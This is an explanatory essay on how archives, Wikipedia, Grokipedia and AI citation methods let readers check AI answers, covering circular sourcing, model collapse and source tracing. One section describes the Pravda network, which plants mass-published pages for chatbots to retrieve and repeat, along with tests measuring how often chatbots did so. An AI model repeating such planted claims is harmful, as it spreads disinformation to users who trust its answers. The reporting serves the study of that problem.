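**Rate limits** are already in place. They let a publisher leave its articles in the archive while making them slow to copy. This works against a scraper using a few computers, but Digiday describes one account that tried to open about a million Financial Times articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 internet addresses. That is fewer than two articles per address, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also stop anybody who wanted to read two articles. The newspaper could trace the requests to one account, but people can use the Wayback Machine without an account. Requiring a login would make limits more effective, but readers would lose their anonymity. The Archive admits its current limits sometimes block real people.

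**Delayed access** would let the archive copy an article at once and open it to the public later. The publisher would have to trust the archive with the text, and the archive would have to turn readers away until then. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt who runs websites suggested giving the Internet Archive a private feed on these terms and described similar arrangements with academics. Delays are long established in scholarly publishing, where many journals reach the digital library JSTOR only after a few years. No large news publisher seems to have announced such a deal with the Internet Archive. The Guardian's limits come closest, but they set no date for opening the articles.

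Delaying access to archived copies would protect income from fresh news better than income from old articles. AI developers want old articles for training, and the pattern of blocks suggests that publishers worry more about training than about search. A fixed delay would also prevent readers from checking an unannounced edit made an hour after publication. Opening a copy only when the publisher's page disappears or changes might work better. CLOCKSS similarly opens its copies of journals that are no longer available elsewhere. Publishers sometimes withdraw an article because it is libellous or invades somebody's privacy, so a person would still have to review some copies before release.

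**Reading-room access** means that an archive keeps the whole text but shows it only inside a library. National libraries that collect websites under legal deposit often work this way. In Britain, each deposit library can show a given item to only one reader at a time. Publishers risk little under such rules, and a historian or journalist can still check what an article said. But someone at home who doubts a chatbot's account of last year's council vote is unlikely to make the trip.

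**Depositing hashes** would give away even less. For each version of an article, the publisher would send an outside body a hash and keep the text. A subscriber who had saved the article could later prove that it matched what the newspaper published, even if the newspaper had since changed it. The two sides would first have to agree on which text to hash, leaving out advertisements and stray spaces. The hashes would also be useless if nobody had saved the text. If Salon had deposited only hashes, nobody could use them to recover its 250,000 articles. Depositing hashes makes more sense as an addition to delayed access, with the hash published on the first day and the article later. No major newspaper appears to do this yet.

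**Machine-readable signals** would let a site allow archiving and refuse AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on AI preferences in 2025. In its drafts from that year, a site can put this line in robots.txt or send it along with each page:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The line covers how a page is used, regardless of which crawler fetches it. If the site sends the line with the page, the archive will save it as part of the server's reply and can pass it on to anyone who requests the archived copy. This would close the gap that Pixel Envy identified, at least for companies that honour the line. The group missed its first deadline, August 2025, and was still debating the drafts at the end of that year.

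Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, proposed CC signals in June 2025. These let the holder of a collection attach conditions to its use by AI, such as giving credit or contributing money to its upkeep. Cloudflare launched a simpler version in September 2025, which distinguishes between search, AI answers and AI training. Cloudflare can easily add these signals to millions of sites, but it has acknowledged that some companies may ignore them.

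All of these signals are requests, like robots.txt. A publisher that replaced its hard block with a signal would be trusting companies it may be suing to honor the signal, and the archive could not promise that they would. Publishers in the United States and Britain are lobbying for laws that would force crawlers to identify themselves, which would at least make it easier to see who ignores a signal.

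Some newsrooms have invited the Archive to preserve their work. Its programme Today's News for Tomorrow, run with journalism organisations, archives more than 300 local newsrooms free of charge, Graham said on the podcast. That is close to the number of local outlets that block the Archive. These newsrooms give up some control over their old articles but no longer depend on their own servers to keep them. The offer will probably appeal less to a large chain that hopes to sell its back catalogue.

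## How can reference works stay independent of the AI systems that use them?

A reader who can't get an original article, or doesn't know which one to look for, may try an encyclopedia. For most people that means Wikipedia, which AI companies also use as training text and as a source of pages to retrieve. Wikipedia is a useful check on an AI answer as long as its editors don't get their facts from chatbots. If they do, the article and the answer will agree even when both are wrong.

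### What lets a reader check an article

Volunteers on English Wikipedia found AI-written passages in the article on *Estola albosignata*, a beetle species. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the passages cited real German and French sources that had little to do with the text, and that the French one was about a different creature.

Any reader could have found this mistake. Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026) describes Wikipedia's rule of verifiability as a test of whether a reader can check a claim against a source, not whether the claim is true. A reader who follows the footnote can see that the source covers something else. The article's history shows when each change was made and by which account, so the reader can find who added the passage and check that person's other edits. On the discussion page, readers can ask what the source was supposed to show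 and see what editors have argued about before. They can also delete the passage themselves, except on a small number of locked pages.

All this works only if enough people do it. English Wikipedia has had a volunteer group for cleaning up AI text since 2023. The Chinese edition has pages for similar work, but some are still placeholders, according to 林. In a small edition, a few people can take control. A review for the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that from about 2011 to 2020, a group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia slanted its history articles towards nationalist views and blocked editors who objected. The edit history was public throughout, but too few independent editors were left to act on it.

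### The dispute over neutrality

Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to give each view roughly the weight that reliable sources give it, so the balance of an article depends on which sources count as reliable. English Wikipedia's editors keep a public list, Perennial Sources, that rates outlets they have repeatedly argued about.

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger, now a leading critic of the site, thinks its source ratings are partisan. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he describes the site's outlook as globalist, academic, secular and progressive, and says this is why editors accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. He wants Wikipedia to drop its source blacklists, name the volunteers who hold power, and allow parallel articles that each declare a viewpoint. The investor David Sacks, quoted in Observador's *Elon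 Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025), complains that left-wing activists defend biographies against reasonable corrections. He says the damage spreads because Google ranks Wikipedia highly and AI companies train on it.

The critics could be right even if everyone follows the rules, because an article can still lean one way if the people who rate sources do. A reader who checks each sentence will find it supported, but won't see the report that editors were not allowed to cite. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found some evidence of a lean when they compared articles on US politics in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Wikipedia's articles were closer to Democratic views, although the gap was smaller in those that editors had revised many times.

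Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who has clashed with several of these critics, replies that many of them want to rehabilitate claims that fact-checkers have discredited. Even if that is true of some critics, the ratings could still be unfair. Her better argument is that Wikipedia's rules and disputes are public and anyone can join in. According to an article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, quoted by DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, this openness makes bias "visible and contestable".

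This reply works better for slanted wording than for omissions. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). He says that Wikipedia's article about him has no errors but also no criticism of his work. A reader couldn't tell from the page that criticism is missing. Sanger's parallel articles might reveal such gaps, but a reader who wanted to settle a disputed fact would find two answers and still have to check the sources. Naming powerful volunteers would make them more accountable, but it could also drive them away, since members of Congress who object to Wikipedia's content have already demanded names.

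### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI

Elon Musk responded to the complaints by having an AI system write an encyclopedia. His company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now claims more than 6 million on the site's home page. Espinosa Wang (2026) reports in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* that, by Musk's account, xAI's model Grok processed a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, changed them and added material from elsewhere on the internet. Wikipedia's licence permits this copying. Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can use a form to suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

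Its defenders argue that an AI system can read far more than volunteers can. Adair, who would give Grok's writing a D in one of his courses, still thinks it finds details in obscure places that Wikipedia's editors miss and could add balance to some articles. Nuseir Yassin, who makes online videos, judged a 10,000-word article about himself to be 95% accurate. The article wrongly said he was divorced, and he was pleased that he could report the error without "begging an anonymous editor", according to IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* In the early months, Grok typically ruled on a suggested edit in about three minutes, according to figures from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism that DiResta and Robertson cite.

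But 95% accuracy still leaves many errors in a long article. If 10,000 words contain 500 claims, 25 of them are wrong at that rate. Adair found 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry about him, though Grok seemed to have made up only seven of them. A second entry confused him with a baseball player of the same name and said he had managed the Chicago White Sox. Both entries carried a label saying that Grok had checked the facts.

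Corrections also depend on xAI keeping the system running. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia stopped ruling on suggestions around 24 April 2026, without any announcement. Readers who asked it to mention SpaceX's stock market listing in June got no decision, and by August 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The researchers also compared Wayback Machine captures of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. In late September Grok began checking entries and handling suggestions again, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported.

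Grokipedia publishes a log of suggestions, but it is a poor substitute for Wikipedia's edit history because readers cannot rely on it to find out how a claim got into an article. After Grok apparently rewrote much of the site on 14 March, many suggestions pointed to passages that no longer existed, and their status in the log changed from accepted to rejected. Nine of ten early corrections to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

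### Which sources Grokipedia uses, and who cites it

*Epistemic Substitution* compared about 337,000 citations from Wikipedia with 257,000 from Grokipedia. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia relied more on government documents, company pages, advocacy and other reference works. The government documents may help readers, because they can be the primary source for a claim that a newspaper only reports. But a company's page about itself is usually a worse source than independent reporting.

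*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares the sources cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia, using Wikipedia's own ratings. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable" made up 2.9% of citations on Wikipedia and 5.4% on Grokipedia, while those rated "generally reliable" made up 12.7% and 7.7%. Sanger could fairly object that this judges Grokipedia by a list he disputes. However, the paper also found that Grokipedia cited websites that outside ratings consider weak. DiResta notes that it cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times, which few critics of Wikipedia would defend.

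DiResta also reports that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles tend to be longer. If Wikipedia's articles had twice as many citations of the same quality, the share with at least one bad source would rise from 53% to

1 − 0.47² ≈ 78%.

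The comparison of individual citations doesn't have this problem.

Other companies' AI answers cite Grokipedia. The search-data company Ahrefs found about 356,000 such citations in March 2026, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, according to DiResta and Robertson. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. A reader who follows a Grokipedia link to check an AI answer finds more AI-written text.

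### How an error comes to look confirmed

Wikipedia can end up in the same position if AI text gets into its articles. Suppose the beetle article had developed like this:

1. A chatbot wrongly tells somebody that the beetle's larvae live in fig trees.
2. That person adds the claim to Wikipedia and cites a real source about something else.
3. The owner of a gardening website copies the claim from Wikipedia without saying so.
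4. A careful editor notices that the footnote doesn't support the claim, looks for a better source and cites the gardening website.
5. Somebody else asks a chatbot about the beetle. The system retrieves the article and the website and states the claim with links to both.

Both links now work and both pages support the claim, so the answer would pass an audit of citation support. The reader can discover the problem only from the order of events. Wikipedia's history shows when the claim first appeared there, and an archived capture may show that the gardening website didn't have it yet.

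Wikipedia's editors call this circular sourcing "citogenesis", a word from a 2011 comic strip. People did it without AI, but a chatbot makes the first two steps much quicker, especially for subjects that few editors know anything about.

The second source in this example adds no evidence, because it would have repeated the claim even if the claim were false. Suppose a careful source is nine times as likely to state a claim when it is true as when it is false. If the claim starts at even odds, one such source makes it 90% likely. A second, independent source raises that to about 99% (odds of 81 to 1), while a copy of the first leaves it at 90%.

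Nobody seems to have measured how often the whole loop occurs, but parts of it have happened. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, uses software to look for AI text in students' work. One instructor traced some of the flagged text to existing Wikipedia articles, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). DiResta describes a false claim that her research team had censored 22 million tweets. The claim came from an online commentator and appeared in written testimony in the Congressional record before it reached her Grokipedia entry. Grok also added a false claim that was not in the testimony, and took about two weeks to correct the errors after she reported them.

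### Pages planted for AI systems to repeat

Someone can also start this process on purpose. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human visitors but published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, so researchers suspect they are meant for crawlers.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about false stories from the network, and about a third of the replies repeated them. In a later test of four chatbots by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, only 5% of replies repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The two teams asked different questions, and some of NewsGuard's took the false story for granted. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots mostly used these sites when they could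 find little else on the subject.

Both tests are too old to be strong evidence about current models, but the explanation makes sense. A false claim about a major battle competes with thousands of other pages, while one about a small company may be the only information available. Wiki Education's technology chief, Sage Ross, reports a similar problem on Wikipedia, where even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits quickly.

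### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

On 24 November 2025, in its first guideline on large language models, English Wikipedia told editors not to use them to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors voted for a broader ban on using them to generate or rewrite any article text. The vote was 40 to 2 according to Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content*, and 44 to 2 according to Notabilias.

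Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions. Editors may accept an AI system's "basic copyedits" to their own writing if the system adds no content, according to the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). They may also use AI to translate articles from other editions if they know both languages well enough to check the result. An early copy of the guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, allowed "refinements", a vaguer term. It also says that a suspicious writing style is not enough reason to punish an editor.

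Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Ross makes the narrower criticism that current models, though they can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, usually fail to match a particular claim with a particular source. This is consistent with the audits of AI answers, and verifiability depends on that match. The ban would still make sense if models became much better at this, because readers can't use AI text in Wikipedia, even when it is accurate, as an independent check on the AI system that wrote it.

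The German edition adopted its own ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Enforcing such a ban can leave gaps in coverage. On the night of 26 June, one administrator deleted more than 150 articles in 69 minutes. Bluewin's *Über 150 Artikel in einer Nacht gelöscht* reports that most came from a single user, who had created 377 articles with ChatGPT. One of the deleted articles was about the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, whose leader the US military had just killed. Readers who looked up the gang found no article until volunteers wrote a new one.

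### How much AI text is there?

A Princeton study found that people used AI to help write about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024, according to Observer (2026). The detector Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). The rise from 5% to 20% doesn't reliably show how fast AI use grew, because the second figure includes drafts, many of which never become articles. The later fall could mean that fewer people were submitting AI text or that more were disguising it.

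All these percentages describe new pages. The share of AI text across English Wikipedia is probably much lower, because most of its 7 million articles existed before ChatGPT, although people may have edited them since.

The figures also depend on the detector. When Wiki Education ran years of old student work through Pangram, Pangram flagged nothing written before late 2022. This is good evidence that it rarely mistakes older human writing for AI text, but the test does not show how much AI text it misses or how often it wrongly flags people who have picked up a chatbot's style. To delete an article quickly, English Wikipedia editors need more evidence than a detector's score, such as a source that doesn't match the text.

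### When does AI text damage later models?

AI-written pages can also end up in the training data for new models. If developers train one model on another's output, train a third on the second's output and so on, quality can fall with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse, and rare subjects tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 is about little-known beetles, and each model writes 10,000 sentences to train the next. The chance that none of those sentences is about such beetles is

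(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

Once that happens, later models cannot recover the subject, because they train on nothing else.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that a small language model got worse when it was repeatedly trained on its own output. After several rounds, it responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits. The decline was much milder when they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

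What matters most is whether AI text replaces the older material or is added to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out both cases for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation learns only from the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. If developers keep all the earlier data and add the same amount each time, the error of the nth model is

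1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first's. This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

AI companies can keep their old datasets and filter new pages, so a sudden collapse of commercial models seems unlikely. A gradual loss of knowledge about rare subjects is harder to rule out, because real training data does not grow in such equal steps. Circular sourcing can mislead readers even if models never collapse, since even an excellent model can retrieve the page about fig trees and repeat it.

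### What each remedy misses

Collections from before late 2022, like old offline copies of Wikipedia, omit later events such as SpaceX's stock market listing, and they contain claims that scientists or courts have since corrected. Their text may also have been wrong from the start. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written thousands of articles on Scots Wikipedia.

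**Signed authorship** shows who takes responsibility for a text, but people can sign something that a chatbot wrote. It suits newspapers and scientific journals, which name their authors. Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, and the edit history already links each change to an account. Requiring real names would make it harder for banned users to return, but it would expose volunteers who write about violent gangs or authoritarian governments.

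**Human review** catches these errors only if the reviewer opens the sources, which is slow. If checking an article takes an hour (a guess), the 377 articles by one German user would take more than nine 40-hour weeks. Ellia Lebleu, who proposed English Wikipedia's ban, said editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Even a reviewer who opens the sources could approve the claim about fig trees once it cites the gardening website, unless they also compare the dates.

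**Several reference works with different editors** offer the best protection against one group's bias, since a fact that one leaves out may appear in another. According to Observador, Grokipedia begins its article on gender with a binary based on biological sex, while Wikipedia begins with social and cultural aspects. A reader who sees both at least learns that the definition is in dispute. But agreement between the two means little when Grok copied the article from Wikipedia. Encyclopedias with paid editors are more independent but cover far fewer subjects, and probably none has an entry on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. To check a claim about it, a reader would have to find the work of an entomologist who has studied it.

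## How can an AI system show where its answer came from?

An AI system can spare the reader some of this searching by showing its evidence beside the answer. It can do this in several ways, which differ in how much the reader can confirm without trusting the company. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes to 14 AI models, and one of the answers is a useful example for comparing these methods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A nurse who read this would want to check the dose and the starting week.

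### A link added afterwards

The weakest method is to write first and look for sources later. The model writes the claim about aspirin, perhaps from training alone, and a second program searches the web for a page that resembles it. According to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), the "double-check" feature in Google's Gemini app works like this. It highlights parts of the answer and shows similar results from Google Search.

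The nurse would see a link to a page such as a hospital's advice on aspirin in pregnancy. He could confirm that somebody else gives the same advice, but not where the model got it. The agreement is also weak evidence, because the program searched for pages that agree. Suppose the model had wrongly written 18 mg, and five pages out of a hundred contained the same error. A search for the model's own sentence would probably bring up those five. A program that also showed the pages that disagree would be a much better check.

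Another AI model often checks whether a cited page supports the claim, and models do this badly when the page is on the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on legal citations by swapping the cited page for another page from the same court case. The models flagged between 38% and 61% of the wrong pages, but also between 10% and 44% of the correct ones.

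### A link to a page the system read first

With retrieval, the system fetches the guideline before the model writes, and the answer links to it. The nurse now knows which document the model was given. He may also find it easier to tell which claim a link belongs to. Google used to put most links at the end of an AI answer or in a side panel but now places them next to the relevant text, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) dates the announcement to May 2026.

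The model may still have answered from its training instead. The link also leaves the nurse with a lot to read, since two of the four guidelines Zhang and colleagues used are each more than 100 journal pages long.

### A pointer to the passage

Anthropic offers software developers a feature that narrows the search for an answer's source to a few sentences. Anthropic explains that the developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences before the model sees them. The model marks the sentences it is relying on. The software then copies those sentences from the document and adds their position, such as a page number or a count of characters from the start.

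Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that these pointers lead to a real place in the document. The guarantee is believable because the software copies the words, so the model can't misquote them, although it can still pick the wrong sentence.

The nurse would see the guideline open at the right page, with a sentence or two highlighted, and could compare them with the claim in seconds. He might miss an exception in the next paragraph if he read only the highlighted text. Positions can also go out of date: if the publisher adds a paragraph near the start of the guideline, the cited text will no longer be at the 41,200th character.

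### A quotation that ordinary software can match

Zhang and colleagues told each model to copy the supporting words from the guideline. A program with no AI in it then searched the cited section for those words. Anyone can repeat this check by searching the guideline for the quotation in a browser or PDF reader, and the AI company has no control over the result.

The quotation for the aspirin claim, which includes "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia", matches the guideline. The nurse can see that it supports the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention week 12. The quotation also starts in the middle of a sentence, after the words that identify who the advice is for. If the full sentence is about women who already have high blood pressure, the quotation is genuine but doesn't support giving aspirin to anyone else.

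Quotations often supported only part of a claim. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source text, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quotation, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. An AI model judged the support. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts and mostly agreed with it.

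The 37.1% is not an accuracy rate. Across all 14 models, only 2 of the 7,049 claims with a matched quotation conflicted with what they quoted. When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, it had usually left out a detail, such as week 12. When an AI model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so Claude had mostly quoted too little, which seems fairly easy to fix. Most models improved when the instructions asked for quotations covering every point. The researchers had the questions written from the guidelines to make sure the guidelines contained the answers, so models would probably do worse on questions from a real clinic.

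Matching is also rarely letter by letter. Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in capitals and symbols, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. *GRACE* (2026), which checks quotations from Canadian statutes, needed looser matching because the model it tested often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. Lawyers quote statutes this way too, but leaving out the words in between can reverse the meaning, so an AI answer should mark every cut.

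In PDF files, line breaks and stray characters can make an exact search fail. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) describes a program that accepts the closest passage when this happens, if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. If the score were the share of matching words, a ten-word quotation with one wrong word would score 0.9 and pass, even if the wrong word were the dose. The nurse therefore needs to know whether the match was exact.

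### A dated copy of the source

The nurse may no longer find the quotation if the medical society revises its guideline after the model has read it. To prevent this, the system could save the page in a web archive when it retrieves it, and cite that capture along with its hash. The nurse might see something like this:

```
Quoted:   "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia"
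Source:   clinical guideline, section on pregnancy
Capture:  Wayback Machine, 3 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC
SHA-256:  7c1e09ab...
```

If the society's website gave a different dose a year later, he could open the capture and find the old one. The hash would let him confirm that a copy from another library was the same file. An outside archive has to hold the capture, because if the AI company kept it on its own servers, he would have to trust the company again.

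No major chatbot appears to routinely cite archived copies of web pages. Doing so would send archives a huge number of requests, although a popular page would need only one copy until it changed. Some publishers would refuse to have their pages archived, and an archive's crawler may receive a different page from the one the model retrieved. A nurse could also mistake withdrawn advice in an old copy for current advice, so the citation should link to the live page as well.

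Even a complete citation covers only the sources the system chose. British guidance for women at raised risk of preeclampsia recommends 75 to 150 mg of aspirin a day from week 12. It would have supported the starting date and shown the nurse that doctors elsewhere use higher doses. If the answer cites only the American guideline, he won't learn this from it, even if the quotation, capture and hash are all correct.

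### Tracing an answer to training data

These citations all depend on a document the system can point to. When a model writes from training alone, the nearest equivalent is to search its training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, makes this possible for its Olmo models by publishing the data behind them. Its tool OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, highlights phrases in an answer that appear word for word in that data and shows the documents that contain them. For one model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

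Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 sorts it in advance. Its index treats every token as the start of a passage and arranges the passages in order, as a dictionary arranges words. To find a phrase, the software looks in the middle of the index, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats. Each step halves what is left, so about 40 steps are enough for trillions of passages. The tool then works as follows:

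1. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest phrase that also appears in the training data. It drops any phrase that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive phrases. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase, so phrases that are long or contain rare words get the lowest scores. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's test, it keeps 23.
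3. It fetches up to ten documents for each phrase.
4. It merges the overlaps and ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer.

One tool searches an Olmo model's training data for text that matches the model's answer. The search took about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in the model's training data. The tool usually gives the web address of the original page, so a reader can judge the source.

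Many of the matches don't help. In Ai2's own test, an AI judge rated the top-ranked document relevant for only 63% of answers. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked a newer Olmo model for a short biography of himself. The biography included the false claim that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere. The tool matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about somebody else. For the aspirin claim, it might well match "to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" to a page that recommends another dose.

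A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same wording from many other pages. It may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which the tool can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), for example, reports that OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first after the researchers renamed the variables in longer snippets of code. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which influential training texts did not state the fact. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes, or even as supporting evidence. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she finds the connection intuitive.

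The direct way to establish that a document caused an answer is to remove the document from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) retrained models to check its estimates of which texts had mattered. This took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single chip. Statistical estimates take less computing, but they depend on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method gave the result they wanted.

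*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (Ai2, 2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated the influence of 5.68 million of Olmo 3's 1.26 billion training documents on its scores on four tests. They then made the model "unlearn" the literary documents that had most influenced its social reasoning score. That score fell further than when the model unlearned random documents from the same category. This is fairly good evidence that certain literary texts help the model reason about people, but the method can't identify the source of a single sentence in an answer.

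According to Ai2, OLMoTrace would work on any model whose training data is available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep theirs private for commercial and probably legal reasons, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tracing can expose copyrighted and personal material. A company could run such a tool on its own data and show users the matches, but users couldn't confirm that it had searched all of the data.

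### A shared record of claims and objections

A nurse who checks the aspirin claim helps nobody else unless they make the result public. A 2025 proposal for a "full epistemic stack" describes shared formats and tools for recording the evidence for a claim and the objections to it. One layer would hold observations and documents and record where they came from. Another would link each claim to its evidence and any objections. Readers and the apps they use would decide whom to trust, so the record would not have to settle every dispute. AI systems would do most of the clerical work, and people would check some of it.

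In such a record, the aspirin claim would link to the trials behind it and to the American and British guidelines. If both guidelines relied on the same trials, the nurse would see that they were not fully independent of each other.

Scientists already have a format for recording where a single claim came from. A nanopublication contains the claim in machine-readable form, its source, and a note of who published it and when. It uses the standards of the Semantic Web, a long-running effort to make facts on the web readable by computers. Noual (2026) argues in *The MMM Data Model* that Semantic Web technologies suit settled facts but leave out the open questions, hunches and disputed claims that make up much of research.

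Noual's alternative, MMM, lets people write in ordinary language. Each contribution has a type and a permanent identifier. A link between two contributions is itself a contribution, so someone can dispute whether a trial supports a claim without disputing the claim. MMM can hold contradictory contributions. The design resembles that of OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map that combines a simple fixed structure with labels that contributors choose freely.

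MMM has a working app, Myrmex, and Noual has run a pilot. Noual presents both as evidence that people can build the system and start using it, which is a more modest goal than helping a stranger catch a wrong dose.

Supporters of the epistemic stack expect adoption to be the hardest part, and say that many ambitious projects of this kind have achieved little. A shared record is not much use until it covers the questions people have, and few people will contribute to it before then. Noual sees the same problem in the Semantic Web, and designed MMM to be useful to a single researcher from the first day. Supporters of the epistemic stack hope instead that AI can fill the record with much less human labour, but a record written by AI would not be an independent source until people had checked it.

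### Archives that run their own systems

Archives and libraries can also build AI search for their own collections. *Co-creation of AI technology, empowering curators of cultural heritage information* (Scharnhorst, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a European project that ended in 2025. DANS, a Dutch archive for research data, worked with ShareMusic, a Swedish centre for inclusive arts. ShareMusic's collection includes scientific articles, recordings of performances, and the kind of newsletters that often disappear.

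The partners first set up an archive with Dataverse, free software with about 137 installations worldwide, and added catalogue fields for details such as art form and how a person can interact with a work. They then built a chatbot that visitors to ShareMusic's website can turn on and question in ordinary language. The chatbot searches the collection and returns a written summary with a list of results. The design calls for a model that runs locally, so the archive doesn't have to send questions to an AI company.

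The project produced a working assistant on a public website, and the team has used the same method on articles from a research methods journal. Scharnhorst and colleagues admit that the final version is "rather standard" and that the website is not yet fully accessible, a shortcoming for an organisation that works with disabled artists. Their paper describes how they built the system but doesn't test its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the assistant makes fewer mistakes than a commercial chatbot.

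The archive has the advantage of choosing the documents and keeping the originals. A visitor who doubts a summary can open the recording it describes or ask a curator.

Zhang and colleagues built their system on a collection about music and disability, and they have published the code, including the program that matches quotations. A hospital library could use it to build a similar system for medical guidelines. The nurse could then check an aspirin dose in his own library's system. The librarians would have to decide which countries' guidelines to include.

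## Does it matter if almost nobody checks the sources?

Links, quotations and archived copies can expose a mistake only if somebody looks at them, and very few readers of AI answers do. It may not matter much if few readers check an encyclopedia article, because one who does can correct it for everybody else, but a chatbot's answer may have only one reader.

### How often people open the links

The most widely quoted figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. When Google showed them an AI Overview, they clicked on one of its sources about 1% of the time. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the same data more closely in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) and noted that a phone may show no sources until the reader taps "Show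 more".

The 1% is a rough figure. Pew counted only the first three sources in each Overview and looked them up in April, when Google may have been citing different pages. But if a page was in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the Overview. Even if the true rate was three times as high, people didn't click on a source 97% of the time.

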